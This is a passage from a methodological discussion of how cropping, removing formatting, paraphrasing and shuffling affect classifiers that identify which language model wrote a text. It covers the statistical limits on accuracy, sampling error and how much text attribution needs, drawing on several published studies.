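T2 removes the Markdown markers for headings, lists, quotations, code, bold and italics, along with HTML tags, indentation and surplus white space. Links keep only their visible text. Ordinary punctuation and capitals stay:

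```
Unripe: Leave them uncovered on the counter until they soften.
Ripe: Eat them within two or three days.
Cut: Wrap them and refrigerate; use within 24 hours.
Cold slows ripening,
```

T3 converts variant characters to a standard form, puts everything in lower case, deletes punctuation and symbols, and runs the lines together. Words, numbers and word order survive:

> unripe leave them uncovered on the counter until they soften ripe eat them within two or three days cut wrap them and refrigerate use within 24 hours cold slows ripening

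T3 is therefore surface normalisation applied to a cropped text. Cropping removed the title, the compliment and the closing offer, all likely places for a model's stock phrases. It also removed half of this answer, whereas it would have removed only 7.5% of a 400-word answer. The rule also jumps at 50 words, so a 50-word answer keeps 40 words but a 51-word answer keeps only 21. About 95% of the answers in the study were longer than 50 words, so few fall near the jump, but cropping still takes a larger share from models that write briefly.

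For the paraphrased views, the researchers used GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 and did not tell it which model had written the text. In P1, their program chose the sentences according to the prompt, so the choice could not reveal the source. It skipped headings, fragments and code. In P2, they instructed GPT-4o mini to reword everything but keep every fact, name, number and qualification, as well as the broad arrangement of paragraphs and lists. P2 can therefore leave much of the behavioural signal in place. The T3 treatment in P1* and P2* then removes most of that signal. This treatment presumably includes the cropping step, since T3 builds on T1.

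The instructions for P2 also set a target length of 85% to 115% of the original, but the researchers accepted any paraphrase that wasn't empty. A tester who perturbs text with a language model should check a sample of the results, because a paraphraser that sometimes returns the text nearly unchanged will make a fingerprint look more durable than it is.

Sun and colleagues asked models to answer in at most 100 words, or in plain text without formatting. Prompt instructions like these are a useful control, but they are not perturbations in this sense, because the model writes a different answer and there is no intact version of the same text to compare it with.

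### Fixed-classifier and retrained-classifier tests

Training text and test text can each be intact or perturbed, which gives four possible experiments.

| | Test on intact text | Test on perturbed text |
|---|---|---|
| **Train on intact text** | *Baseline*: how recognisable the property is to begin with | *Fixed-classifier test*: how well an existing classifier copes with the change |
| **Train on perturbed text** | *Reverse transfer*: whether cues learned from perturbed text also work on originals | *Retrained-classifier test*: how much usable signal remains after the change |

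The two tests on perturbed text can give very different results. Suppose Model A uses bold type in 95% of its answers and Model B in 5%. Independently of that, A uses the phrase "such as" in 70% of its answers and B in 30%. A classifier trained on intact answers will be right 95% of the time by relying on the bold type alone, which is such strong evidence that the phrase never changes its prediction.

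Now someone pastes the answers as plain text. The fixed classifier finds no bold type, so it attributes every answer to B and scores 50%. A classifier retrained on the plain answers learns to use the phrase "such as" and scores 70%. A tester who ran only the fixed classifier might wrongly conclude that removing the formatting had made the two models indistinguishable.

A fixed-classifier test suits someone who already has a classifier and wants to know whether it will work on text copied from emails or web pages. If accuracy falls, the tester should check which models the classifier predicts. In the invented example, all the errors are answers by A that the classifier attributed to B, which suggests that it defaults to B when its main cue is missing.

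Retraining the classifier on altered text is the right test of whether that text still contains information about the model. It is also realistic for many alterations, because an observer can often reproduce them. Anyone who receives text without formatting can strip the formatting from their training examples. An observer who can't tell how a text was altered can train on a mixture of intact and altered examples. A claim that an alteration protects a model's identity therefore needs to be tested with a retrained classifier.

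Sun and colleagues retrained the classifier for each transformation. Their project page says they "train sequence classifiers on the transformed outputs", and the paper attributes its results on paraphrased text to classifiers trained on paraphrased text. Their high accuracies on shuffled or rewritten answers therefore measure the signal that remained after the change, but don't show that a classifier trained on ordinary answers would have been accurate on the altered ones.

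Modarres and colleagues almost certainly retrained as well, though they never say so. They recomputed all features for every view, and fitted the vocabulary and scaling on the training part of each fold. Their accuracy from the 25 behavioural counts also points to retraining. T3 sets most of these counts to zero, so a classifier trained on formatted text would probably have fallen close to chance, but accuracy was still about twice the chance level. The code they are releasing with the paper could confirm this.

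Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, ran all four combinations on a related task, distinguishing machine-written text from human writing. Their detector, SurpMark, uses a small language model to measure how surprising each token of a text is. It sorts these values into a few levels, such as "predictable" and "highly surprising", and counts how often each level follows each other level. It then compares these counts with two reference tables, one built from human texts and the other from machine texts. The reference texts serve as training text, so the four combinations come from paraphrasing the references, the test texts, both or neither.

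Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 50%.

| Texts and source model | Nothing paraphrased | References only | Test texts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Llama 3 8B | 97.8% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| Stories, GPT-NeoX 20B | 94.3% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
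| Encyclopedia passages, Llama 2 13B | 96.1% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 94.0% |

When the test texts had been paraphrased, using matching references made SurpMark slightly worse in all three cases, by up to 1.8 points. This may be because SurpMark only measures closeness to two average profiles, which paraphrasing may make more alike, and does not learn which differences matter. Matching the training text to the test text usually helps a classifier that can learn new weights, but it isn't guaranteed to, so a careful tester reports results with and without matching.

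### What an alteration can do to the signal

When a retrained classifier does badly, either the signal has gone or the classifier is too weak to find it. A standard result from statistics puts a ceiling on what any classifier could achieve. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives it for human and machine writing, but it applies to any two sources. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that Model A produces the text $x$ in the test, and $Q(x)$ the probability that Model B does. The *total variation distance* between them is

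$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if the two models produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

If the two models are equally likely, the best possible classifier always names the one more likely to have produced the text. Each text $x$ then contributes half of the larger probability to its accuracy. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them, and each model's probabilities add up to 1, so

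$$\text{best accuracy}=\frac12\sum_x\max\{P(x),Q(x)\}=\frac12+\frac12\,\text{TV}(P,Q)$$

For the invented pair of models, only the bold type and the phrase matter, so there are four kinds of answer. Model A produces both cues in 66.5% of answers, only bold in 28.5%, only the phrase in 3.5% and neither in 1.5%. Model B's figures, in the same order, are 1.5%, 3.5%, 28.5% and 66.5%. The gaps between the models are 65, 25, 25 and 65 percentage points. Half their sum is 90 points, so the distance is 0.9 and the best accuracy is 95%. Removing the formatting leaves only the phrase, which lowers the distance to 0.4 and the best accuracy to 70%.

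Nobody knows $P$ and $Q$ for real models, and a real classifier may be much less accurate than the best possible one. Sampling error aside, a measured accuracy $a$ implies only that the distance is at least $2a-1$. An accuracy of 60% implies a distance of at least 0.2, but at 50% the bound is zero, which is true of any distance. A test with a retrained classifier can therefore show that signal remains, but can't rule it out.

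The same mathematics limits what an alteration can do. Suppose that a perturbation turns two different texts, $x$ and $x'$, into the same text. The gap between the models on the merged text is

$$|(P(x)-Q(x))+(P(x')-Q(x'))|\le |P(x)-Q(x)|+|P(x')-Q(x')|$$

If both original texts were more likely under the same model, the total gap stays the same. If they were more likely under different models, the gaps partly cancel and the total shrinks. The rule that the total can't grow is called a *data-processing inequality*. It also holds for a paraphraser that chooses its wording at random, provided it treats a given text the same way whoever wrote it. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) uses the inequality in a proof about rewritten text, and *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) states it for a family of distance measures. With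 eight candidates instead of two, altering the text still can't raise the maximum achievable accuracy.

The alteration must not depend on which model wrote the text. If a tester paraphrases only Model A's answers, the classifier can use the paraphraser's habits to identify Model A, and accuracy may go up. This can also happen by accident, for instance if one model's answers come through a website that removes formatting while another's come directly from its maker.

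### Why measured accuracy can still rise

Measured accuracy sometimes rises after an alteration that looks harmless. When Modarres and colleagues tried to tell Gemma 2 27B from its student, Gemma 2 2B, the combined accuracy for all eight views was 76.94% on intact answers and 77.07% after cropping.

This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which concerns the best possible classifier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for observers with limited abilities. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of classifiers that an observer can use, $X$ the text and $Y$ the property. The uncertainty that remains after reading the text is the best average score that any of those classifiers can achieve:

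$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ gives to the correct answer $y$ after reading $x$. The *usable information* is the amount by which reading the text reduces the uncertainty:

$$\text{usable information}=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the uncertainty when the classifier sees no text. Their example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, the encrypted and plain versions are equally informative, because either can be worked out from the other. But an ordinary language classifier can learn almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decrypting it greatly increases the usable information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, such processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

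Text perturbations can help in the same way. A program that counts "Overall" and "overall" as different words has fewer examples of each. Converting the text to lower case lets it learn one weight from all of them. Cropping might help by removing openings that vary a lot but have little to do with the source.

In the Gemma case, however, no such explanation is necessary, because the rise of 0.13 points amounts to two answers out of about 1,600. The main results also give a different intact accuracy for the same pair, 77.94%, and different figures for the separate signal groups, so the two sets of results presumably come from different runs. Measured against the higher baseline, cropping lowered accuracy by 0.87 points. Since two measurements of the same intact accuracy differ by one point, smaller changes are too small to interpret with confidence.

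### Sampling error

If a classifier's true accuracy is $a$ and the test contains $n$ independent answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Two models and 799 prompts give 1,598 answers, so near 50% accuracy the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/1598}$, the 1.25 percentage points mentioned earlier. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a classifier that guessed at random would usually score between 47.5% and 52.5%. At 77% accuracy the standard error is about 1.05 points, which is eight times the rise in the Gemma result. Eight models give 6,392 answers, and at 81% accuracy the standard error is about half a point.

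A tester can use these numbers to decide how many prompts to collect. To distinguish 52% accuracy from guessing, the tester should aim for a standard error of no more than one percentage point, which takes at least 2,500 answers. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. For a property with a weak baseline, such as the difference between neighbouring strengths of fine-tuning, 799 prompts are too few to show whether a perturbation has removed a signal of one or two points.

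The formula treats the answers as independent, but they aren't quite, because answers to the same prompt share a subject and an awkward prompt can make all of them hard to attribute. The *bootstrap* gives a better estimate of the error if it resamples whole prompts, which keeps related answers together. Each repetition draws 799 prompts at random from the 799, allowing repeats, and recomputes the accuracy using all the answers to the prompts drawn. The spread of the results after a thousand repetitions estimates the error.

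Modarres and colleagues leave standard deviations out of their tables but report that the largest was 3.2%. If this is the standard deviation across the five test folds, it is roughly what sampling alone would produce. A fold in a two-model comparison has about 320 answers, so its measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points when accuracy is near 50%.

An intact and a perturbed view contain the same answers, so comparing them calls for a different calculation, based on the answers the classifier got right in only one of the two views. If it got $b$ answers right only in the intact view and $c$ only in the perturbed view, the change in accuracy is $(c-b)/n$, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. Suppose that cropping made 100 correct predictions wrong and 102 wrong predictions correct. The net gain would be 0.13 points, as in the Gemma case, with a standard error of 0.9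 points. Publishing the prediction for every answer lets readers do this calculation, which they can't do from the two accuracies alone.

Large tables of results contain some surprising numbers by chance. With eight views and six sets of features, one pair of models yields 48 accuracies. Even if every classifier were guessing, two or three of the 48 would probably fall outside their 95% intervals. The tester should therefore choose the main comparison before seeing the results. Retraining also adds variation, especially for neural networks, which start from random weights. Training each network several times shows how large that variation is.

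For a summary figure, the tester can report how much of the advantage over guessing survives. With baseline accuracy $a_0$, perturbed accuracy $a_1$ and chance level $c$, the share is

$$\frac{a_1-c}{a_0-c}$$

In the invented example, accuracy fell from 95% to 70% with a chance level of 50%, so 44% of the advantage over chance remained. This figure becomes unstable when baseline accuracy is close to chance, because the denominator (baseline accuracy minus chance) is then little more than sampling error.

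### Length as a hidden cue

Models differ in how much they write, and most perturbations preserve that difference. In the Modarres study, cropping removes 30 words from nearly every answer, so the longest answers remain the longest. The paraphrases in P2 are meant to be roughly as long as the originals, and surface normalisation deletes hardly any words. A classifier can therefore use length in all eight views.

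The behavioural features give a rough idea of how much this helps. After T3, the counts of punctuation, headings, lists and line breaks are zero, leaving little besides length and repetition. Logistic regression on these features still picked the right model out of eight 25.6% of the time, about twice the chance level. So some of the accuracy that survives heavy perturbation may come from length rather than word choice. An observer can legitimately use length only when they have the complete answer rather than a quotation from it.

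A tester can remove the length cue by giving every text the same length. Chen and Khisti paired each human text with a machine text and cut the longer one to the word count of the shorter. In a separate experiment on the amount of text, Modarres and colleagues used windows of exactly 50, 100, 200 or 400 words, taken only from answers with at least 400. Models that seldom write 400 words contribute fewer answers to such a test, so unless the tester evens out the numbers, a classifier that always names the most common model will score above 12.5%. Sun and colleagues' limit of 512 tokens removes the cue only partly, because answers below the limit still differ in length.

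### Cumulative steps and missing baselines

T1, T2 and T3 each add a step to the one before, so the drop in accuracy from T1 to T2 shows the effect of removing formatting from text whose beginning and end have already been cut. Removing formatting alone may have a different effect. Suppose a model always opens with "Certainly!" and always uses bold labels, and either habit is enough to identify it. If cropping comes first, accuracy stays the same until the formatting is also removed and then collapses, so formatting seems to have been the whole signal. If the steps were reversed, the opening would seem to be the whole signal.

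A tester can separate the effects of the steps by applying each one alone and in every combination. Three steps give eight combinations, including no alteration, and the Modarres views cover four of them. None of those four removes formatting from an uncropped answer. T3 also alters capitals, punctuation and symbols together. The study's lexical features ignore capitals from the start, so any drop in lexical accuracy at T3 must have another cause, such as the loss of punctuation from the character sequences.

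Studies are hard to compare because they combine different alterations. Sun and colleagues removed punctuation, Markdown and surplus white space together but did not crop the text, a combination that matches none of the eight views.

A score on altered text also needs a baseline from the same texts before alteration. On DetectRL, a benchmark for detecting machine text, Chen and Khisti report AUROC scores for SurpMark of 81% to 90% on unaltered text from three subject areas. On paraphrased text from the same benchmark, with intact references, SurpMark scored over 99% for each of three kinds of paraphrase. Fast-DetectGPT, a rival method, scored 70% to 71% on the unaltered text and 83% to 98% on the paraphrased text. When different methods all improve this much, most likely either the paraphrased test set was easier or the alteration affected human and machine texts differently. Without a score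 for the same texts before paraphrasing, readers can't tell from the 99% how much signal the paraphrasing removed.

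## Cutting the text short

People shorten texts in different ways, and each way removes different clues.

| Operation | Everyday case | Clues lost | Clues kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the beginning | A preview shows the first few lines | Conclusion, closing offer of help, total length | Greeting and opening words |
| Keep a window from the middle or end | A journalist quotes a passage | Opening words and total length, and from a middle window also the ending | Wording and layout inside the window |
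| Crop both edges | Someone deletes the greeting and the sign-off | Opening and closing phrases | Most of the body, and differences in length |

### What the first word reveals

Sun and colleagues cut every answer after a fixed number of tokens and measured how accurately a classifier identified the model that wrote it. With a single token, accuracy was about 50% both among the five chat models, where chance is 20%, and among the four instruction-following models, where chance is 25%. Accuracy rose with longer text and began to level off beyond 256 tokens (roughly 190 English words). The experiment can't show whether text after the first 512 tokens helps, because even the baseline classifier's input is limited to 512 tokens.

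The first token is so informative because chat models have habitual openings. ChatGPT often began with "Certainly" or "Below is", while Claude tended to refer back to the question with "According to the text" or "Based on the text". Let $p_k(w)$ be the share of model $k$'s answers that begin with the word $w$. With $K$ equally likely models, the best possible accuracy from the first word alone is

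$$\frac1K\sum_w \max_k p_k(w)$$

Suppose Model A begins 40% of its answers with "Certainly" and 60% with "The", while Model B always begins with "The". The larger of the two models' shares is 0.4 for "Certainly" and 1 for "The", so the best accuracy at identifying the model from the first word is 1.4 divided by 2, or 70%. If both models had the same share for each word, the sum would be 1 and the best accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

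Base models lack these habits. Their most frequent first words overlap heavily and include "the", "and", "of", "to" and "in". These words suggest that the models were often continuing a web passage from mid-sentence, where the next word depends more on the passage than on the model. Decoding may add to the contrast, because the instruction-following models always took the most likely token, which makes openings more uniform, while the base models sampled at a temperature of 0.6. But decoding can't be the whole explanation, because the chat models ran at their default sampling settings and were just as recognisable from one token.

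A clue that consists of a single word is easy to lose, for example when someone deletes "Certainly!" before pasting an answer into an email.

### Short answers and shortened answers

Sun and colleagues also told the four instruction-following models to answer in a single paragraph of at most 100 words. A classifier trained and tested on these answers scored 93.0%, compared with 96.3% for the ordinary ones. We can learn little about cutting from this result, because the models wrote new answers. For example, when asked about replacing Brie in a recipe, ChatGPT ordinarily gave a numbered list of five cheeses with their names in bold. Its short answer was a complete, plain paragraph that recommended four of the same cheeses in less than half as many words.

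Short, complete texts can be very easy to attribute. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked one model from each of five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) for news articles, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews of 90 to 220 words. They told the models not to use titles, opening or closing remarks, lists or Markdown. Four fine-tuned classifiers, including a version of Sun and colleagues' classifier, still scored between 99.5% and 99.6%, compared with 20% for chance.

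There were about 30,000 training texts per model. With 1,000 per model, the Sun-type classifier scored 95.4%. Logistic regression on a much simpler measure, the Binoculars score, reached only 45.6% on the same texts. Binoculars detects machine writing by comparing how predictable a text is to two related language models. Length could still serve as a weak clue, since Claude's texts averaged 199 words and Mistral's 162.

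About a hundred words can therefore be enough if the classifier is strong, there is a lot of training text, and the candidate models come from different families. However, none of these texts was an excerpt, and an excerpt may contain only words that any model would have written.

### Cropping both edges

Modarres and colleagues tested shortened text with their T1 view, which takes 15 words from each end of nearly every answer. Accuracy at telling their eight models apart fell for every group of signals.

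| Signals | Intact | Cropped | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 52.42% | 48.78% | −3.64 |
| Stylometric | 60.72% | 58.93% | −1.79 |
| Lexical | 80.07% | 76.27% | −3.80 |
| Semantic | 66.04% | 60.81% | −5.23 |
| All four combined | 81.41% | 76.14% | −5.27 |

The combined classifier kept 92% of its advantage over random guessing, which would be right 12.5% of the time. This loss is small, but the cut also removes little of a long answer.

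Of the four groups, the semantic signal lost the most. This is odd for a measure of meaning, because removing the first and last 15 words seldom changes what a long answer is about. The embedding probably reflects how an answer opens and closes as well as its subject. The grammar and vocabulary measures, which draw on the whole text, lost the least. Cropping also removed the small benefit of combining the groups, so the lexical counts alone did as well as all four together.

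Closely related models are harder to tell apart, so the same drop in accuracy removes more of the advantage over guessing. Across the six pairs of four Llama models, cropping lowered combined accuracy by 1.1 to 4.2 points. For the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1, it fell from 62.1% to 58.1%, a loss of a third of that advantage. Each of these accuracies has a standard error of more than one point, so the differences between pairs may be due to chance, but accuracy fell for all six.

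This test can't separate the effect of losing the opening from the effect of losing the ending. To separate them, a tester could crop each edge alone, then both together.

### Beginning, middle and end

To find where in the answers the signal lies, Modarres and colleagues took windows of 50 to 400 words from the beginning, centre and end. Their clearest published results are for the most heavily altered view, full paraphrase followed by surface normalisation. Accuracy was about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or centre, about 27% with 50 words from the end, and about 50% with the full answers. The 50 words from the beginning or centre kept about a quarter of the full answers' advantage over guessing, and those from the end kept nearly 40%.

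The ending gave higher accuracy at every window length compared. Accuracy also rose with the number of words for raw answers and for answers with only surface normalisation, and it started higher for both.

The first-word result, which shows how telling an opening can be, concerns raw text. The study that found the ending more useful used paraphrased text, and rewording is likely to replace a stock phrase such as "Certainly". Surface normalisation in that study also appears to include the cropping step. If so, its "beginning" window started at about the sixteenth word of the paraphrase and left out the opening. Sun and colleagues never tested endings. Together, the results suggest that the opening is a strong clue in raw text but is easily lost in rewriting, after which the later part of an answer is more useful.

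It is less clear why endings hold up better. Models may begin by restating the question, which would make their openings alike in content, and differ later in what they recommend or whether they offer further help. Sun and colleagues found "let me" and "know if" among the characteristic phrases of Gemma, and both are probably fragments of "let me know if", a typical closing phrase. A paraphraser would reword such an offer but might well keep it.

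A tester should also rule out an effect of the token limit. The generating models could write at most 2,048 tokens, so longer answers would have broken off before their conclusions. If some models hit the limit more often than others, a classifier could use the missing conclusions as a clue, much as unfinished answers pointed to Gemini in Žatuchin's collection.

### Why more text helps, and why it helps less and less

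Suppose an observer knows the probability that each of two models, A and B, gives to every token of a text. The evidence for A after $n$ tokens is the sum of the *log-likelihood ratios*:

$$\Lambda_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_A(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_B(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A positive total favours A. If A wrote the text, the terms have a positive average $D$ but vary widely, with standard deviation $s$. After $n$ tokens the total is $nD$ on average. If the tokens were independent, the total's standard deviation would be $s\sqrt n$, so the ratio of its average to its standard deviation would grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$, and doubling that ratio would take four times as much text.

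Neighbouring tokens depend on each other. Once a list has one bold label, the next nine labels are nearly certain to be bold too, so they add little evidence about the author. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) accounts for this with an *effective-sample-size ratio* $\rho$, so $n$ real tokens carry as much evidence as $\rho n$ independent ones. In the paper's simulation, where each token's score has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous one, $\rho$ is about 0.54, so 1,000 tokens carry as much evidence as about 540 independent ones.

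Correlation between neighbours slows the growth of accuracy without stopping it. What does stop it is variation between whole texts. One answer may be full of a model's habits from start to finish, while another follows the wording of a supplied document so closely that it shows few habits anywhere. Reading more of the second answer mostly confirms that it is uninformative. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation, from text to text, of the average evidence per token. If the evidence is roughly normally distributed and equally strong for both models, then

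$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2/(\rho n)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Longer texts shrink the second term under the root but leave $\tau^2$ as it was. The figures below are invented, with $s/\sqrt\rho$ set to ten times $D$.

| Tokens | Accuracy if all texts are equally revealing ($\tau=0$) | Accuracy if texts differ ($\tau=D/1.5$) |
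|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 68% |
| 100 | 84% | 80% |
| 400 | 98% | 88% |
| 1,600 | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| No limit | 100% | 93% |

In the last column, the first 100 tokens raise accuracy by 30 points above guessing and the next 1,500 add only 12.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows the same pattern in real data for a different inference, whether a document was part of the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model. For 1,616 pairs of research papers, the AUROC was 58.7% using the first 16 tokens of each paper and 72.6% using the first 4,096. The rest of each paper added 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. More text could hardly help because random variation from token to token accounted for only 9% of the variance among research papers, compared with 45% among shorter documents from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange.

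Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) prove in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* that the error rates of their tests fall exponentially as the text gets longer, even though each token depends on all the previous ones. Their method compares how improbable a text is under a known model with how improbable that model's own writing is expected to be. They also show that for some pairs of models, no test's error rates can fall faster than exponentially. These guarantees require the model's token probabilities, or enough samples to estimate them, and an alternative source that is distinguishable from the model. They do not cover a classifier trained on a few hundred labelled answers.

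### How much text is enough?

Most direct work on minimum length concerns the neighbouring task of telling machine writing from human writing. Janga and Zhan derive the number of tokens that a detector needs if it averages one score per token:

$$n^*=\frac{(\sigma_0 z_{1-\alpha}+\sigma_1 z_{1-\beta})^2}{\rho\,g^2}$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the average scores per token of machine text and human text, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations for human and machine text. The detector may wrongly flag a share $\alpha$ of human texts and must catch a share $1-\beta$ of machine texts, and $z_q$ is the $q$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0.2$, $g=0.25$, $\sigma_0=\sigma_1=1$ and $\rho=0.54$, the detector needs 298 tokens.

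The amount of text needed is inversely proportional to the square of the average difference per token, so an edit that halves this difference quadruples the amount needed. This may partly explain why accuracy on raw answers levelled off after a few hundred tokens, while accuracy on paraphrased and normalised answers kept rising up to the full response. The two studies also used different classifiers and different amounts of training text.

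The formula assumes that the gap and the standard deviations stay the same at every length, and real scores can violate this badly. Janga and Zhan used 200-token passages to set thresholds that should wrongly flag 5% of human passages, then applied them to 10-token passages. Binoculars wrongly flagged 29.4%, because an average over ten tokens varies much more than one over 200. A detector that uses plain log-likelihood wrongly flagged only 1.0%, because its scores for human text also fell at short lengths, which moved them away from the threshold. With a separate threshold for each length, Binoculars caught 10.5% of machine passages at 10 tokens, 21.6% at 50 and 59.1% at 200.

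Trained classifiers can need far less text. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a simple classifier using a language model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 84.0% on 25 characters of research writing, 96.0% on 100 and 99.0% on 150. The researchers retrained it at each length on the same kind of text, whereas Janga and Zhan's detectors were not trained on labelled examples. Neither set of figures gives a minimum length for attribution, which depends on the candidates, the classifier and the training text.

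### Training on long text and testing on short

A classifier trained on full answers may treat shortness as evidence. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, found that one wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word excerpts from human writing as machine-written at its default threshold. A threshold fitted to human text of the same length reduced this to 1.5%, and the detector still caught 79.4% of machine-written excerpts. Training on excerpts as well barely changed the false-alarm rate (1.3%) and lowered the catch rate to 67.3%.

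If one of several candidate models usually writes briefly, a classifier trained on full answers may attribute any short quotation to that model. The classifier would then have low accuracy on quotations even if they still contained features that identify their source, so the tester should also retrain it on excerpts of the same length.

### Reporting a length test

A single accuracy figure for "truncated text" is of little use to a reader whose texts are a different length. A curve with points at, for example, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 words shows where accuracy rises and where it levels off. The unit has to be explicit because some published curves use tokens and others use words or characters.

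Every point on the curve should come from the same texts. If a tester uses every answer that is long enough for each point, the 400-word point will contain only long answers, perhaps from fewer models and on different subjects, and the curve will mix the effect of length with the effect of selection. Modarres and colleagues avoided this with their 400-word minimum, but their curve therefore describes only models' long answers. It ends at about 50%, while the same combined features scored 55.87% on all the answers after the same alterations.

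A study should report the window's position as well as its length, because the first 50 words of a text and the last 50 gave different results. Windows at random positions represent quotations better than openings do, unless people tend to quote the first lines.

Small dips in a score as the text gets longer usually mean little. In the linear-probing study, a standard neural network scored 96.9% on 100 characters, 92.6% on 125 and 99.8% on 175. Longer text can't contain less information, so the dip must come from training or sampling.

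An observer who has to act on single texts also needs a rule for texts that are too short. Janga and Zhan estimate the catch rate at each length on separate validation texts and withhold a verdict at any length where even the upper confidence limit for that rate is below a chosen floor. With a floor of 50%, the rule allowed verdicts only from Binoculars at 200 tokens. With a floor of 80%, it allowed none from any of their three detectors at any length up to 200 tokens. The same rule works for attribution if the observer replaces the catch rate with accuracy for each candidate model.

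## Removing formatting, shuffling words and losing parts of the text

Cutting a text short leaves the rest as the model wrote it. Other common changes, such as pasting an answer into a plain-text field or scanning it with poor software, keep most of the length but alter the text throughout.

### Stripping formatting, capitals and punctuation

Modarres and colleagues removed surface features from their cropped answers in two steps, first the formatting (T2) and then the capitals, punctuation and symbols (T3). The table's last column shows how much of the intact text's advantage over guessing remained after both steps.

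| Signals | Cropped | Formatting also removed | Capitals, punctuation and symbols also removed | Share of the intact advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 48.78% | 41.88% | 25.59% | 33% |
| Stylometric | 58.93% | 56.34% | 49.62% | 77% |
| Lexical | 76.27% | 72.48% | 67.76% | 82% |
| Semantic | 60.81% | 56.23% | 50.94% | 72% |
| All four combined | 76.14% | 71.86% | 67.04% | 79% |

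The behavioural counts lost 7 points when the Markdown was removed and another 16 when the punctuation was removed. Punctuation matters so much partly because it marks where sentences end. Without punctuation or line breaks, a program can no longer count sentences or paragraphs.

The lexical signal weakened least, which makes sense because none of these steps deletes a word. It still lost 8.5 points after cropping, probably mostly because the character sequences include punctuation. The stylometric signal has a similar weakness, since software that labels parts of speech relies partly on capitals and punctuation and probably mislabels more words without them.

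A small neural network gave nearly the same picture, with combined accuracy falling from 77.5% on cropped text to 68.2% at the end.

Accuracy was already lower for closely related models, so it had less room to fall. Across the six pairs of Llama models, the two steps together lowered combined accuracy by another 1.0 to 3.6 points, to between 57.1% and 66.8%, where guessing gives 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy from the behavioural counts fell to 50.06%, about the same as guessing.

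Sun and colleagues altered their texts in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version. In one version they removed punctuation, Markdown and surplus white space, leaving only the words. In another they kept the marks for bold, italics, headings, numbered lists, bullet points and code, and replaced all other text with "xxx". They also shuffled the words of the words-only text and, separately, its letters.

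| What the classifier received | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four instruction-following models (chance 25%) | Four base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Markdown only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Words only, in order | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words only, shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters only, shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |

Removing everything except the words lowered identification accuracy by 2 points for the chat models and 12 points for the base models. Markdown can explain little of the drop for the base models, because they write mostly plain text and could be identified from Markdown alone only 38.5% of the time. The rest of the drop presumably came from losing punctuation and line breaks. The researchers removed all these marks at once, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

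For chat models, the 2-point loss is much smaller than the 9-point loss from the same kind of removal in the Modarres study. That study also removed capitals and used texts that had lost their openings and endings, but the amount of training text may explain more of the difference. A network trained on 10,000 answers per model has had more opportunity to learn other clues than a classifier trained on about 640. The loss from removing a feature therefore depends on what else the classifier can use, and a small study may overstate how much protection the removal gives.

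### A sufficient cue can be unnecessary

Different cues often point to the same model. This can explain why, in the chat results, removing the Markdown and punctuation together hardly lowered accuracy, even though Markdown alone was enough to identify the right model 73.1% of the time.

Suppose that an observer is trying to tell which of two models wrote an answer, and that bold type and word choice each independently point to the right model in 90% of answers. The two cues agree on the right model in 81% of answers, agree on the wrong one in 1%, and disagree in 18%. When they disagree, the observer has to guess and is right half the time, which adds 9% for a total of 90%. That is the same accuracy as with one cue, so removing either one doesn't lower accuracy, but removing both leaves the observer guessing on every answer.

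Removing a cue measures what it adds to the other cues, while isolating it measures how informative it is alone. Formatting is a strong cue alone but adds little to the others, so a tester who ran only one of these experiments would underrate or overrate it. For the same reason, a provider that stripped the Markdown from its chat model's answers would barely hide the model.

Sun and colleagues found clear differences between models in their use of bold type, headings, numbered lists and bullet points, but smaller differences in their use of italics. Gemini was the exception and used far more italics than the other chat models. Google's open model Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern.

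### Asking the model for plain text

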